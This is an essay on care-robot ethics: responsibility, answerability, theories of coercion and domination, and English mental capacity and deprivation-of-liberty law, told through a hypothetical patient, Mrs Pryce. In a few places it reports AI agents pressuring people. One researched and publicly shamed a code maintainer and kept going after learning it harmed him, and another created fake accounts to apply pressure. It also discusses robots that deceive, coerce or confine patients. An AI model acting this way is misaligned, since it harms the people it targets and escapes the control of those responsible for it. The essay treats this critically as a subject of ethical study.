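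Van Wynsberghe and Robbins give the example of an elderly person who asks a robot for a fourth glass of wine. They point out that it is unclear whether a good robot would fetch it. But the robot has to either fetch it or not. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, reply that a machine without moral reasoning applies whatever answer its programmers gave it. Formosa and Ryan would usually have the robot fetch the wine, because people do not normally override one another's choices for the sake of health.

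They also describe three kinds of case in which a safe machine is not enough. Doing nothing may allow harm, one person's safety may conflict with another's, or safety may conflict with a different value, such as a patient's autonomy. A robot designed only for safety might try to make sure a patient always took her medicine, regardless of what she wanted.

The eight contributors to the paper by Poulsen and colleagues replied separately and disagreed with one another. Fabio Fossa challenged the idea that a machine can do a morally demanding job without having a moral role. He argued that if a task requires moral agency when a human does it, fully automating the task hands over the moral role too. Corti lacks such a role only because the operator still does much of the work. Susan and Michael Anderson build ethical machines but would keep humans involved where people disagree about the ethics.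 Winfield agreed that robots with explicit ethical reasoning were not inevitable, but he thought it premature to call for an end to their commercial development because only laboratory prototypes existed.

Fossa is right that a robot that offers Mrs Pryce tablets must respond to her refusal somehow, even if only by doing nothing. But it need not weigh her reasons. Its makers could program it to stop and tell her doctor, who would weigh them.

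Formosa and Ryan want machines to do more when asking a human would be impossible, too slow or too inefficient. Their main example is a driverless car about to crash, but decisions in care are seldom that urgent. Mrs Pryce's antibiotic can wait for a phone call, and the review of her hours is weeks away. "Too inefficient" is also a worryingly loose condition, since an underfunded service could apply it to almost any conversation with a patient. Even the robotic triage nurse they imagine could use a points score agreed by doctors, with no moral reasoning of its own.

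### Whether anyone is left to blame

If a machine does make a decision and it goes badly, there may be nobody to blame. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued in 2004 that learning machines break the usual link between a machine and the people behind it:

- People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it sufficiently.
- The maker and operator of a learning machine cannot, even in principle, predict its future behaviour.
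- They are therefore not responsible for what it does.

Giving up such machines would avoid the problem, but *The responsibility gap* (2004) dismisses this as unrealistic. Continuing to use them leaves a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

Sparrow made a related argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. He argued that the programmer is not to blame if she warned the army that the weapon might choose badly, and the commander is not to blame if its choices went beyond his orders. Punishing the weapon would be pointless because it cannot suffer. He concluded that armies should not use such weapons, since a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths.

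Neither argument shows that people are blameless when outcomes are unpredictable. A manufacturer may not be able to predict which refusal its robot will misjudge, but testing can show that the robot misjudges some, and roughly how often. Anyone who then puts it into people's homes is taking a foreseeable risk. Similarly, a hospital manager who leaves one nurse in charge of forty patients cannot predict whose call bell will go unanswered, but she is to blame when one does.

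Formosa and Ryan consider the responsibility gap a practical problem. Legislators can make manufacturers or owners legally responsible, or require them to buy insurance, and dog owners are already held responsible for animals they do not fully control. They concede that this might leave what Danaher calls a "retribution gap", because some people want to see a particular wrongdoer punished. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* goes further, arguing that autonomous systems need not create a responsibility gap and that such a gap would not necessarily be a problem.

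In care, having nobody who will explain a decision may matter more than having nobody to blame for it. Insurance can pay for a broken hip, but Mrs Pryce still needs someone to tell her why her evening visits have stopped. She may also struggle to get an answer if too many people are responsible. *Social Assistive Robots in Healthcare* places responsibility for robot care with caregivers, designers and institutions, and each of them can refer her to the others. *Why care resists coding* (2026) warns that mixed AI and human care can diffuse accountability unless those who organise it keep it clear which people must answer for it.

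### Whether a robot can answer for itself

Answerability means being open to a demand to explain and justify what one did. Kropf (2026) argues in *Should Care Robots Answer?* that care robots have a limited form of it. He distinguishes it from accountability, which makes someone a fit target for serious blame. Someone can be answerable without having intended anything. In his example, a robot bumps into a nurse, who bumps into a patient, who spills hot coffee on herself. The patient did not see the robot, so she is entitled to ask the nurse for an explanation, which may clear him.

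Kropf then imagines a robot that leads a discussion in a care home and reveals private information about a resident, Tom. If another resident had done this, Tom could have demanded an explanation, and Kropf sees no good reason he should not demand one from the robot. Its programmed and learned priorities guide its actions much as reasons would, and it can report them.

Kropf thinks a good explanation must also be sincere. Because a robot has no moral commitments, it can be sincere only in a minimal sense, when its statements reliably reflect the processes behind its actions. He concludes that robots are answerable but not accountable. According to the University of Graz's *Kropf, Spöck und Werner* (2026), he and two colleagues call robots suitable targets of "thin blame" in another article, without claiming that they are moral agents.

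Even minimal sincerity is hard to guarantee, because a model's explanation may not match how it reached its decision. Kropf rules out conscious deception by care robots. That looks optimistic now that Mythos 5 has created fake accounts to pressure someone.

His account also looks circular, as he acknowledges, because being answerable depends partly on other people treating you as someone to ask. He regards this as a feature of moral practice. But a care home could use it to claim that its robots are answerable simply because it tells residents to take their complaints to the robots.

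Besides a report, Tom probably wants to know whether the home thinks the disclosure was acceptable and what it will change. If the robot says "I'm sorry, Tom", that doesn't commit anyone to anything. Kropf objects that sending Tom only to the designers would neglect the robot's own part in what happened. But the home can take the robot's report seriously without asking the robot to justify what it did, just as investigators use a flight recorder after a crash.

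### Who must explain the decision to Mrs Pryce

On the third morning of her antibiotics, Mrs Pryce asks why the robot told her daughter about the tablets when she had asked it not to. The robot should tell her, as accurately as its makers can manage, what it recorded, what it sent and why it rated her refusal as serious. The manufacturer can explain how the robot learns but knows nothing about Mrs Pryce. If her daughter switched on the messages, she should explain that to her mother.

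If the council supplied the robot and authorised it to contact relatives, the main duty falls on the council, because it gave the machine power over Mrs Pryce's private affairs. A named member of staff should tell her whether the message was justified and what will happen next. That person must be able to change the setting, not only apologise for it. The council can get the technical explanation from the manufacturer so that Mrs Pryce does not have to.

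The same applies if next month's review cuts her evening visits. Telling her that the system worked it out would explain where the number came from, but not why it was fair. An officer could justify the cut by saying that money is short, that the council counts certain needs, and that everyone with the same needs gets the same hours. Mrs Pryce might still reply that she cannot undress herself at night and that nobody asked. The officer would then have to consider whether she was right, and would need the authority to restore the visits. The officer should also come in the morning, when Mrs Pryce can follow the explanation and argue with it.

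## What coercion is and whether a machine can coerce

If a machine keeps Mrs Pryce indoors on the afternoon of a friend's funeral, no later explanation can undo the loss, whereas an officer can restore her evening visits the day after the council cuts them by mistake. It is natural to say that she was coerced when the machine kept her indoors, but it is less clear what or who coerced her.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* uses the term more narrowly than everyday speech does, excluding mere disapproval, emotional manipulation and wheedling. It reports that most philosophers think coercion needs a justification, though few think it is always wrong. A care robot might use either of the two kinds of coercion distinguished in Kiener's *Coercion* (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Physical coercion moves or confines someone's body, while volitional coercion usually works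 through threats and leaves the victim to act.

### Threats, baselines and the power to enforce

The modern debate began with a 1969 article by Robert Nozick. Somewhat simplified, he held that P coerces Q into not doing something if:

- P aims to keep Q from choosing to do it
- P tells Q that P will respond in a way that makes doing it less attractive than not doing it
- Q believes this
- Q does not do it, partly to avoid what P announced

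On this account, a threat that fails is not coercion. Direct force is not coercion either, because someone pushed into a chair has not chosen to sit.

Nozick also had to separate threats from offers, since a shopkeeper who gives people bread only if they pay makes a conditional proposal, as a robber does. He compared each proposal with a baseline. Unlike an offer, a threat would leave someone worse off than the baseline. Nozick took the baseline to be the "normal or natural or expected course of events", which can mean either what usually happens or what ought to happen. He imagined a slave owner who beats his slave every day and one morning promises to spare him if he performs some task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen. Where the two baselines differ, Nozick used the one the victim would prefer, so the slave is coerced.

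In a 1987 book, Alan Wertheimer used a moral baseline to define threats. In his view, a proposal is a threat if it would leave someone worse off than she ought to be, and it coerces her only if she also has no reasonable alternative to giving in. *When Treatment Pressures Become Coercive*, a paper on mental health care, illustrates the test with a professional who tells a patient to take her medication or stay in hospital. This is a threat if she came in voluntarily and has a right to leave, but an offer if a court has committed her for six weeks and she can go home early only if she takes the drug.

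Both philosophers focus on how a proposal affects its target. Anderson (2010), in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, looks instead at the coercer's power. He holds that a coercer creates or exploits a large power difference to limit what someone else can do, either directly or by threatening to. Shackling and confinement are central cases because they prevent nearly everything a person might want to do. Denying someone food, shelter or tools can also count. It matters how the victim became weak. Driving a hard bargain with a man who carelessly fell down a hole is exploitation, but it is closer to coercion if the bargainer dug the hole and pushed him in.

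### From persuasion to compulsion

Carers have many ways to influence someone without coercing her. In 2008 the psychiatrists George Szmukler and Paul Appelbaum ranked the pressures that staff put on patients to accept treatment. Persuasion, the mildest, appeals to reason. Interpersonal leverage uses the patient's attachment to a member of staff, who might say he would be disappointed. An inducement offers her something extra for agreeing, and a threat warns her that she will be worse off if she refuses. Compulsion is the strongest pressure. Szmukler (2015) defines it in *Compulsion and "coercion" in mental health care* as using force to make a person accept treatment she has refused. Szmukler and Appelbaum followed Wertheimer in reserving the word "coercion" for certain threats.

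Nordgren (2017), in *How to respond to resistiveness towards assistive technologies among persons with dementia*, gives a longer list for carers whose patients say no to a shower, a meal or a tablet:

1. giving information in a form the person can follow
2. rephrasing the question
3. rational persuasion
4. nudging, which keeps the same options but presents them differently ("It's a lovely day out. Let's go out")
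5. an incentive, such as ice cream after the shower
6. appeal to authority ("This is doctor's orders")
7. deception, such as hiding crumbled pills in food
8. coercion

Nordgren treats deception as close to coercion because the deceived person has not consented, though someone who is coerced may know what is happening. He says that the first three methods exert no pressure. That is doubtful for one of his examples of rephrasing, "You have always liked to do this, haven't you?", because someone whose memory is failing cannot easily check whether she has.

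An emotional appeal can become deceptive when a robot makes it. In *Different forms of informal coercion in psychiatry*, a member of staff recalled telling suicidal patients, "I'd be really sad if you took your own life." This is interpersonal leverage when a person says it and means it. A robot without feelings would deceive Mrs Pryce by saying it would be sad if she skipped her tablet. Nudges can also be harsher than they sound. Kiener mentions an argument that mirrors in supermarket trolleys, installed to make shoppers think about their weight, may shame some people enough to be coercive. A robot that showed Mrs Pryce a picture of her worried daughter after every refusal might have a similar effect.

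People may also put pressure on someone to accept the robot itself. Nordgren would allow the first four methods for this, and perhaps incentives and authority, if the robot is in the person's interests. He rejects deception and coercion because more help from staff is a better alternative.

### Six things a robot might do

The three accounts differ on which actions by a care robot would coerce Mrs Pryce, or someone who depends on it more than she does.

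| What the robot does | Nozick | Wertheimer | Anderson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminds her a fifth time | Not coercion, unless it says it will go on until she gives in | Rarely coercion, since she can usually ignore it | Not coercion |
| Says it will tell her daughter unless she takes the tablet | Coercion, if that is why she takes it | Coercion, if she has a right to privacy and no reasonable way out | Coercion, if the report would expose her to someone's power over her life |
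| Refuses all other tasks until she takes the tablet | Coercion, if it works | Coercion, if she is entitled to the help and cannot manage without it | Coercion, if she depends on the robot |
| Refuses to fetch alcohol | Not coercion | Not coercion | Coercion only as part of a wider restriction |
| Keeps the door locked | Not coercion | Outside his test for threats | Coercion |
| Holds her arm | Not coercion | Outside his test for threats | Coercion, if she tries to pull away |

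A reminder is not a threat, but repeated reminders can wear people down. In *Perceived determinants of the use of coercion*, a study of psychiatric wards for young people, some staff described repeating their persuasion over time to do just that. Staff have other work to do, but a robot can repeat itself all day. Reminders may also sound like commands. In a survey reported in *Could Robots Help Older People with Age-Related Nutritional Problems?*, older people were less willing than younger ones to have a robot remind them about meals and drinks. On Wertheimer's account, much depends on whether the listener can escape. Mrs Pryce can escape into the garden, but a man who cannot leave his bed needs an off switch within reach. *Mapping ethical issues in the use of smart home health technologies* lists being able to switch devices off easily among older people's wishes.

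The robot puts pressure on Mrs Pryce when it makes a report to her daughter depend on what Mrs Pryce does. Telling the daughter is not in itself coercion, even if it breaches Mrs Pryce's privacy. If Mrs Pryce agreed when the robot arrived that her daughter would hear about missed doses, the report leaves her no worse off than she should expect, and the robot is only reminding her of the arrangement. If she asked it to keep quiet, its proposal is a threat, and a serious one because her daughter is already thinking about a care home.

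The robot's reason for mentioning the daughter also matters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Grant Lamond thinks the distinctive wrong in a coercive threat is proposing to do something *because* the other person does not want it. A message intended to get Mrs Pryce medical help could go to her doctor. If the robot mentions her daughter because it has learned that this makes Mrs Pryce swallow her tablets, it is using her fear of losing her home.

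The robot might tell the patient only that its settings will send a message after her third missed dose. The harm would come from the people who chose that setting, so if they chose it to put pressure on her, they have made a threat through the robot, even though the statement sounds like a warning. The distinction matters because Anderson argues in *On the Immorality of Threatening* that threats can be wrong in ways that even false warnings of harm from other sources are not.

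If a robot won't do anything else until its user takes her medicine, whether this is a threat or an offer can depend on the baseline. Suppose the robot has brought Mrs Pryce her tea for a year, but today it won't do so until she takes her tablet. That is a threat by either baseline, provided she is entitled to the help. Now suppose the robot has worked this way since it arrived. Compared with what usually happens, it is offering her tea in return for taking a tablet, just as the slave owner offers a day without a beating. By the moral baseline, which is what ought to happen, it is still a threat if the council supplied the robot to meet her needs, because she needs a drink whether or not she takes the tablet. If we judged by what usually happens, a manufacturer could make the practice look harmless by making it the default, which is a good reason to use the moral baseline in care.

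A robot that refuses to fetch whisky makes no demand, so Nozick's and Wertheimer's tests don't apply. But the refusal may be part of a larger restriction. The philosopher David Zimmerman described a destitute man on an island whose only job offer pays a pittance, and whose would-be employer stops anyone from building a boat. Zimmerman argued that the offer is coercive because the employer has blocked a better option. Similarly, if a family moves the bottles out of reach and replaces the human carer with a robot that will not fetch them, the robot's refusal completes the restriction the family began. *Identification of Ethical Issues and Practice Recommendations* gives the example of a robot that keeps its user from fatty food, and repeats a warning by Amanda and Noel Sharkey that such protection could become a kind of "house arrest".

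The accounts differ most over the locked door. Nozick does not count it as coercion, whereas J. R. Lucas, on whom Anderson draws, called imprisonment the paradigm of coercion. Anderson's account is better for care, because Nozick's conditions require the victim to understand a threat and act on it. They therefore imply that Mrs Pryce becomes harder to coerce as she becomes more confused. By evening she may be unable to follow "If you go out, I shall ring your daughter", but a locked door still stops her from leaving.

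Doors also show how easily software can use force, since a motorised bolt is enough to confine someone. However, in 2024 *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* judged that AI systems could not yet coerce people physically, through violence or credible threats of it, though they could blackmail them.

A robot arm that steadies Mrs Pryce while she gets up is not coercing her, because she wants it there. If she then tries to walk away and its grip does not loosen, the arm is coercing her in Anderson's sense. *Relational Autonomy, Dementia, and AI-Based Care Robots* considers the worry that robots will disregard people's autonomy to stop them falling out of a chair, and replies that absolute freedom does not make sense either. This reply may justify the grip, but a justified grip can still be coercive, as a lawful arrest is.

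### Whether somebody has to intend it

Nozick's first condition for coercion is that the coercer has an aim. Anderson also treats coercion as intentional, and Kiener reports that almost all theorists require a person or group to do the coercing. If care robots have no aims of their own, they cannot coerce anyone, so either the people who set them up are coercing someone through the robot or nobody is.

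Wertheimer's account also makes it hard to treat the robot as the coercer. He sets the baseline by how the coercer morally ought to treat the other person. Eggert observes in *Autonomised harming* that artificial agents have no rights or duties, although our rules about when harming people is permissible rely on both. If the robot has no duties to Mrs Pryce, it cannot leave her worse off than it ought to, so the baseline has to come from what the council, the manufacturer or her daughter owes her.

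Treating the robot as an instrument works well when someone has chosen what it does. *Navigating autonomy, privacy, and ageism in robot home care with aged users*, a study of the home robot ROB-IN, concludes that such robots should never act paternalistically without human supervision. It leaves open whether they may take part in paternalistic acts that people decide on.

Calling the person behind a machine the coercer works less well when the machine finds its own means. Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem* (2026) describes how an AI agent targeted Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain a library of computer code. After he rejected the agent's contribution, it researched him and published a personal attack to try to shame him into accepting it. The person responsible for the agent later contacted him anonymously. Someone who runs such an agent may only want to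 get some code accepted and never think of shaming anybody. That person is answerable for running the agent, but "coercer" fits only loosely because they did not plan the method of pressure.

### A door that locks by a rule nobody wrote

Suppose Mrs Pryce's daughter buys a door lock to keep her mother safe. Its maker trained it on records from thousands of homes, and it stays shut when someone's movements resemble those that came before past accidents. At half past four on a November afternoon, as it is getting dark, Mrs Pryce puts on her coat to post a letter. She is thinking clearly, but the door does not open, even though nobody wrote a rule about coats or dusk.

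The daughter meant the door to hold her mother whenever the lock rated the danger as high, though she did not mean to stop her posting a letter. On Anderson's account that is enough for coercion, because a coercive act need not be aimed at any particular action. A parliament that makes burglary a crime, for example, coerces people it has never heard of. The learned rule makes it harder to foresee when the door will lock, but the purpose was always to confine the mother. So the lock is the daughter's instrument, and the maker shares responsibility for selling a device for this purpose.

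The answer changes if nobody had that purpose. Suppose the landlord of Mrs Pryce's block of flats installs an automatic entrance door that learns to save heat. Slow walkers let out the most warm air, so the door learns to stay shut when one approaches. The landlord wanted lower bills and the engineers wanted an efficient door. On any account that requires an intention to control someone, nobody is coercing Mrs Pryce, although she is just as stuck as before.

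A defender of those accounts can point out that a snowdrift might also trap her without coercing her. Under some definitions of freedom, the snow would not even make her unfree, only unable to leave. Pareto and Coeckelbergh (2024), in *Social Assistive Robotics*, explain that "negative" freedom is the absence of interference by others, and that natural obstacles do not count.

The comparison with snow fails once Mrs Pryce complains. The landlord can change the entrance, and if he leaves it alone, he is choosing to keep a door that he knows will shut her in. He could still say that he only wants to save heat and that her confinement is a side effect, and on a strict reading of "intention" he would be right. Her claim to get out should therefore not depend on whether anyone has coerced her.

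Some theorists drop the requirement of intention. In *Two concepts of coercion*, Ball (1978) argued that the liberal model, in which one agent coerces another, is fatally flawed. *When Treatment Pressures Become Coercive* makes a narrower case with an example from the philosopher Michael Rhodes, in which a notorious mobster asks a grocer for a basket of apples below the market price. The mobster intends no threat, but the grocer agrees out of fear. The paper concludes that a proposal is coercive if its recipient justifiably believes that refusing will leave her worse off.

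Its main example is Alex, whom doctors have committed to hospital several times. A psychiatrist now has no grounds to detain him and only advises him to stay. But Alex can see the bench staff once strapped him to, and a security guard is sitting outside the door, so he agrees. In a second version, a friendly nurse keeps him company in an ordinary consulting room, and the psychiatrist's advice does not seem threatening. Alex's fear in the first version is not unusual. The paper cites a study of 100 people recently admitted to a South London hospital, in which two-thirds of the voluntary patients were unsure whether they were free to leave. *Clinical Relevance of Informal Coercion in Psychiatric Treatment* reports that professionals often apply this kind of pressure without intending to.

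Robots could also coerce people. After the lock has kept Mrs Pryce in once, her robot might say that it is cold outside and she would do better to stay at home. She may then take off her coat because she expects the door to stay shut, even though the programmers meant the remark as friendly advice.

Dropping intention also creates problems. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* describes a similar attempt to define manipulation without it. That definition has trouble with a case in which someone unwittingly fills a man called Daniel with a desire to get drunk, bypassing his reason, but does not manipulate him. The account of coercion avoids some cases like this because it requires a *justified* belief, which rules out groundless fears. But it also requires a proposal that someone can accept or refuse. It therefore covers the robot's advice about the cold but not the heat-saving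 entrance, which involves no proposal.

### Domination without a threat

The political philosopher Philip Pettit holds that a person is unfree when another party dominates her, meaning that it can interfere in her choices without regard to her interests and get away with it. Domination requires no threat or physical restraint. Pettit's standard example is a slave whose master leaves him alone. The slave is still unfree because the master could interfere at any moment.

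On this view, Mrs Pryce's lock may be objectionable even if it has never kept her in. If her daughter can change its settings by phone, or the manufacturer can change them overnight, and neither has to tell Mrs Pryce or listen to her objections, she is free to go out only as long as they let her.

Pettit holds that only agents can dominate. Pareto and Coeckelbergh, who apply the idea to assistive robots, add a structural form of domination that comes from institutions and economic arrangements rather than from any identifiable person. The heat-saving entrance fits this description. Energy prices, cheap construction and software tested on fast walkers may together put slow walkers at a disadvantage that nobody planned. Calling the domination structural avoids blaming someone for planning it, but it should not excuse the landlord, who can still have the door fixed.

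Care is a problem for Pettit because people who need it depend on someone with power over them. Some philosophers, including Eva Feder Kittay, have suggested that some caring relationships may require a power to interfere arbitrarily. Carter (2021), in *The Indirect Approach*, replies that a carer need not dominate a person with dementia if the carer's interventions reliably follow the person's interests, as derived from the person's own values. Her example is Barry, who has expired food in his fridge and has left the gas on. A carer who takes over all his shopping and cooking will keep him fed, but Barry may never get the chance to object to the meals, and he may decline faster because he has less to do. Carter would first change his surroundings so that he can do more for himself.

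She applies the same test to technology. A fridge that orders Barry's food intervenes as directly as a carer who buys it, whereas a device that responds to what he is trying to do works more like an artificial limb. By this standard, a robot supports Mrs Pryce if it tells her where she left her tablets and why she is taking them, but not if it withholds her tea.

However, domination cannot fully replace coercion as a description. *The Egalitarian Objection to Coercion* (Lovett, 2024) sets out a difficulty for any account that locates the wrong of coercion in unequal power. Such an account seems to imply that nobody can object when a much weaker person coerces a stronger one, yet mugging the mayor is still wrong. Similarly, a care home could truthfully say that its robots have no power over residents in general, since any member of staff can unplug them, but this would not help a resident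 while a robot is holding her arm.

### Force from something that cannot relent

A carer at the door could do things that a lock cannot. She might see the letter in Mrs Pryce's hand and offer to walk to the postbox with her. If she kept Mrs Pryce in and later learned that it was a letter of condolence, she could apologise. This difference might suggest that a machine's force is a distinct wrong, because it subjects a person who has reasons to something that cannot understand those reasons.

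There is also a case for preferring the machine. The philosopher Michael Garnett argues that coercion is bad for people because it subjects them to someone else's will, whether or not it also wrongs them. If a machine has no will, being stopped by one may be less humiliating than being stopped by a person. Similarly, Felber, Pageau and colleagues (2021), in *The concept of social dignity as a yardstick to delimit ethical use*, think people may find a robot less intrusive than a human carer for help with washing and using the toilet, because the robot is a tool.

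Human carers also coerce people, often when they are short of time. *The use of deception in dementia-care robots* (Cox, Cheong and Ooi, 2023) summarises research in Norwegian nursing homes, where staff distracted residents, told them white lies, pressured them and threatened to send them back to their rooms. Some residents sat in chairs too deep and low to get out of without help. Cox and colleagues think that a well-resourced home could avoid such chairs. Felber and colleagues cite evidence that elder abuse is more common where nurses are emotionally exhausted. A robot will not get tired or treat a resident more roughly because he swore at it the day before.

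This is a stronger argument for relieving tired staff, which robots can do by carrying laundry, than for letting robots restrain people. The effort involved partly limits how much staff coerce people. A carer who has to stand at a door all afternoon has a reason to ask whether Mrs Pryce needs to stay in, whereas a lock takes no effort to keep shut. Impartiality also doesn't protect people from a bad rule. A faulty update could confine people in every home that has the lock, while a carer with poor judgement affects only one corridor.

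Some of the apparent differences between force used by a machine and force used by a person may also disappear. A lock connected to a language model could prompt Mrs Pryce to say where she is going and open when she explains. That would be a real improvement if it worked, although an apology from the lock would still not commit anyone to anything. The model that kept attacking a software project after receiving information that it was harming a real person is a reason not to assume that such a lock would work.

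Human beings can be just as unyielding. A night guard who has orders to let nobody out, and no one to call, is little better for Mrs Pryce than the lock. Both are worse than the carer because nobody within reach can hear her reasons and open the door. Whoever arranged this added a further wrong to the confinement, and would have done the same wrong by using a padlock. A bell beside the door would remove much of this wrong, provided that it rings where someone is awake and able to release the lock.

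## When a refusal may be overridden, and by whom

Whoever answers the bell beside Mrs Pryce's door needs to know when it is right to keep the door shut. In both ethics and English law, the first question is whether she has the capacity to make that particular decision.

### Soft and hard paternalism

The German Ethics Council's *Benevolent Coercion* (2018) deals with carers who coerce people to stop them harming themselves. It uses "coercion" more broadly than most philosophers do, for any overriding of someone's will, including the "natural will" that a man with advanced dementia shows when he pushes a spoon away. Keeping a walking frame from a patient who depends on it also counts as coercion.

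Paternalism means interfering with a person's choice for her own good. The council calls it hard if it overrides a fully responsible decision, one that the person understands and can relate to the life she wants. It is soft if she cannot make such a decision at the time and would agree to the interference if she could. In professional care, the council holds, hard paternalism is never justified, even when a refusal puts the patient's life at risk. Soft paternalism can be justified as a last resort if the measure:

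- aims to develop or restore her ability to live a self-determined life
- is suitable and necessary, and goes no further than it must
- is the only way to prevent the harm
- does not cause undue or irreversible harm itself
- is one she would consent to if she were able to decide responsibly

Carers must first try to convince the person, however much time and effort that takes, without dramatising the situation or hiding alternatives. The council adds that repeated coercion can wear away a person's self-respect. A robot that often overrules someone about small things, such as a biscuit or a cardigan, might therefore do serious harm over a year even if it passes the test each time.

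### The tests in the Mental Capacity Act

The Mental Capacity Act 2005 sets out comparable conditions for England and Wales. It presumes that every adult has capacity, and anyone who says otherwise must show that incapacity is more likely than not. Others must give a person all practicable help to make a decision before treating them as unable to make it, and an unwise decision does not prove incapacity.

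If someone does lack capacity, others must decide in her best interests, meaning what is good for her overall. They must consider whether and when she will regain capacity, involve her as far as they can, and take account of her past and present wishes, her values and the views of those who care for her. They must also look for a less restrictive option. In *Aintree v James* (2013), the Supreme Court held that decision-makers should try to put themselves in the patient's place. Her wishes matter under this standard but are not always decisive.

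Mrs Pryce's daughter has no automatic power to decide for her. She would need a lasting power of attorney covering health and welfare, or an appointment by the Court of Protection. Most everyday care relies instead on a legal defence. The Act protects carers from liability for acting without consent if they take reasonable steps to find out whether the person has capacity and, when they act, reasonably believe that the person lacks it and that the act is in the person's best interests.

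Restraint has to meet two further conditions. The carer must reasonably believe that it is necessary to prevent harm to the person, and it must be proportionate to how likely and how serious that harm is. A carer who makes a reasonable mistake about capacity or necessity is still protected, but under the Act the restraint must in fact be proportionate, whatever the carer believed. Restraint includes restricting someone's movement whether or not they resist, so a locked door can count even if Mrs Pryce never tries the handle.

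### Whose belief stands behind a lock

The Act protects "a person" from liability, and a robot does not need that protection because nobody can sue it. If the lock keeps Mrs Pryce in, a human being must hold the belief the Act requires, and it may be hard to find one who does.

Suppose Mrs Pryce's daughter installed the lock and is driving home from work when it stops her mother from going out to post a letter. The daughter may believe in general that her mother cannot safely decide to go out after dark. But the Act concerns a particular decision at a particular time, and the daughter knows nothing about the letter. A general belief might be enough for a door that locks between midnight and five, if Mrs Pryce has got lost several times at that hour. It is less convincing when the lock follows a learned rule that nobody can state, because the daughter cannot judge whether the rule has good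 grounds.

Someone who explains belief by its function could object that the lock has a belief, because it has an internal state that responds to evidence and controls what it does, and that perhaps "reasonable" only means "usually accurate". But the Act also requires reasonable steps, such as finding the person's hearing aid, explaining the risk again or waiting until morning. It also gives the carer a reason to be careful that the lock doesn't have, because she loses her protection if her belief was unreasonable.

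A machine's assessment can still be evidence for a human belief, as a thermometer reading is. The strength of that evidence depends on the machine's accuracy and on how often the person refuses without capacity. If a robot assesses capacity correctly nine times out of ten, and a woman has capacity in 90 of her 100 refusals, the robot will flag nine of the ten refusals she makes without capacity and wrongly flag nine of the other 90. Half of its 18 flags are false, so a flag alone does not make incapacity more likely than not. A carer who relied on the flag without speaking to her would hardly have taken reasonable steps.

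### Deprivation of liberty since June 2026

The defence for carers does not cover depriving someone of her liberty. Under Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights, that must follow a legal procedure, and she must have the right to go to court.

On 2 June 2026, in *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland*, the UK Supreme Court overruled the 2014 *Cheshire West* decision. Under *Cheshire West*, people who lacked capacity to agree to their care arrangements counted as deprived of their liberty if they were under "continuous supervision and control" and not free to leave, even if they were content. Judges must now consider the type, duration, effects and manner of the restrictions together, using a prison cell as the comparison in difficult cases. A person without legal capacity can also give "valid consent" if she has a basic awareness of her living arrangements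 and can show that she is happy with them, but nobody should infer consent where there is serious doubt.

A person's objection now matters much more in deciding whether they are deprived of their liberty. In *The Attorney General for Northern Ireland's Reference (Deprivation of Liberty)*, Kelly, Butler-Cole and Ruck Keene (2026) summarise a judgment in which the court treats coercion as necessary for a deprivation of liberty. A person's objection will usually be decisive if the circumstances otherwise look like detention. The court described locking a care home's doors to stop residents wandering into the street as a fairly limited restriction. It also thought deprivation of liberty less likely when someone lives in her own home as she wishes.

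These changes matter for care robots because machines are making continuous supervision cheap, and the law no longer treats such supervision as close to decisive. Under the old test, a robot that watched Mrs Pryce all day and a door she could not open would probably have amounted to a deprivation of liberty if the council had arranged them. Now they may not, provided she seems content.

A robot could help by recording every time she tries the door handle, but it could also stop her objecting. The court accepted that sedatives matter if they can suppress objections, and a robot that chats to a confused woman until she forgets she wanted to leave may have much the same effect. The Department of Health and Social Care tells staff in *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* (2026) that compliance does not automatically mean consent. The guidance treats attempts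 to leave and pushing carers away as possible objections, and warns that people may keep quiet because they fear the consequences or being a burden.

Judges have applied the new test unevenly. Weightmans' *Picking Up The Pieces* (2026) describes a young woman with a learning disability who had 35 hours of one-to-one support a week and lived behind locked external doors. The evidence about her wishes conflicted, and the judge found that she was "clearly" deprived of her liberty. Solicitors Journal's *Re BM (Deprivation of Liberty)* reports that a 16-year-old watched round the clock by at least three staff was not deprived of his liberty, largely because the restrictions protected him and he regarded the placement as home. The judge called the case finely balanced. He would not have found valid consent, because the boy's contentment did not show that he understood the restrictions.

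People who do object may get more protection. One judge found a person's objections to an early evening curfew "compelling" evidence of deprivation of liberty, according to the headline of Promoting Open Justice in the Court of Protection's *P’s objections to early evening curfew are “compelling” evidence* (2026). The same project's *Contesting deprivation of liberty post-AGNI* (2026), whose title uses lawyers' shorthand for the June ruling, reports on a woman who was objecting "as loudly and frequently as her condition enables her to do". The judge said her situation was the very reason the state must provide safeguards.

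Three charities that took part in the Supreme Court case called its ruling "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty*. Their worry is understandable, because people who cannot complain may need outside checks most. The Supreme Court answered that wanting regular reviews for vulnerable people is not a good reason to stretch the meaning of "deprivation of liberty". Other laws offer some protection. In a case about 18-year-old twins whose placement used movement sensors and locked doors, the court found no deprivation and relied on care reviews and independent advocacy instead, according to Mills & Reeve's *Post-AGNI Decision* (2026). Those checks will protect a quiet person only if the reviewer visits and asks what the robot does when that person tries to leave.

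Parliament passed a replacement for the existing authorisation scheme in 2019, but it has not yet taken effect. The government announced a consultation on it in October 2025, according to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Liberty Protection Safeguards resources*.

### Support in place of substitute decisions

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which the United Kingdom ratified in 2009, challenges the whole approach. It says that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and that states must give them access to the support they need to exercise it. In 2014 the UN committee that monitors the convention read this as requiring states to abolish substitute decision-making. If serious efforts fail to establish what a person wants, the committee would base decisions on the "best interpretation" of her will and preferences instead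 of her best interests.

That reading rules out the best-interests test, and in 2017 the committee urged the United Kingdom to abolish substitute decisions. Others read the convention differently. Australia, for example, declared on ratification that it understood the convention to allow substitute decisions as a last resort.

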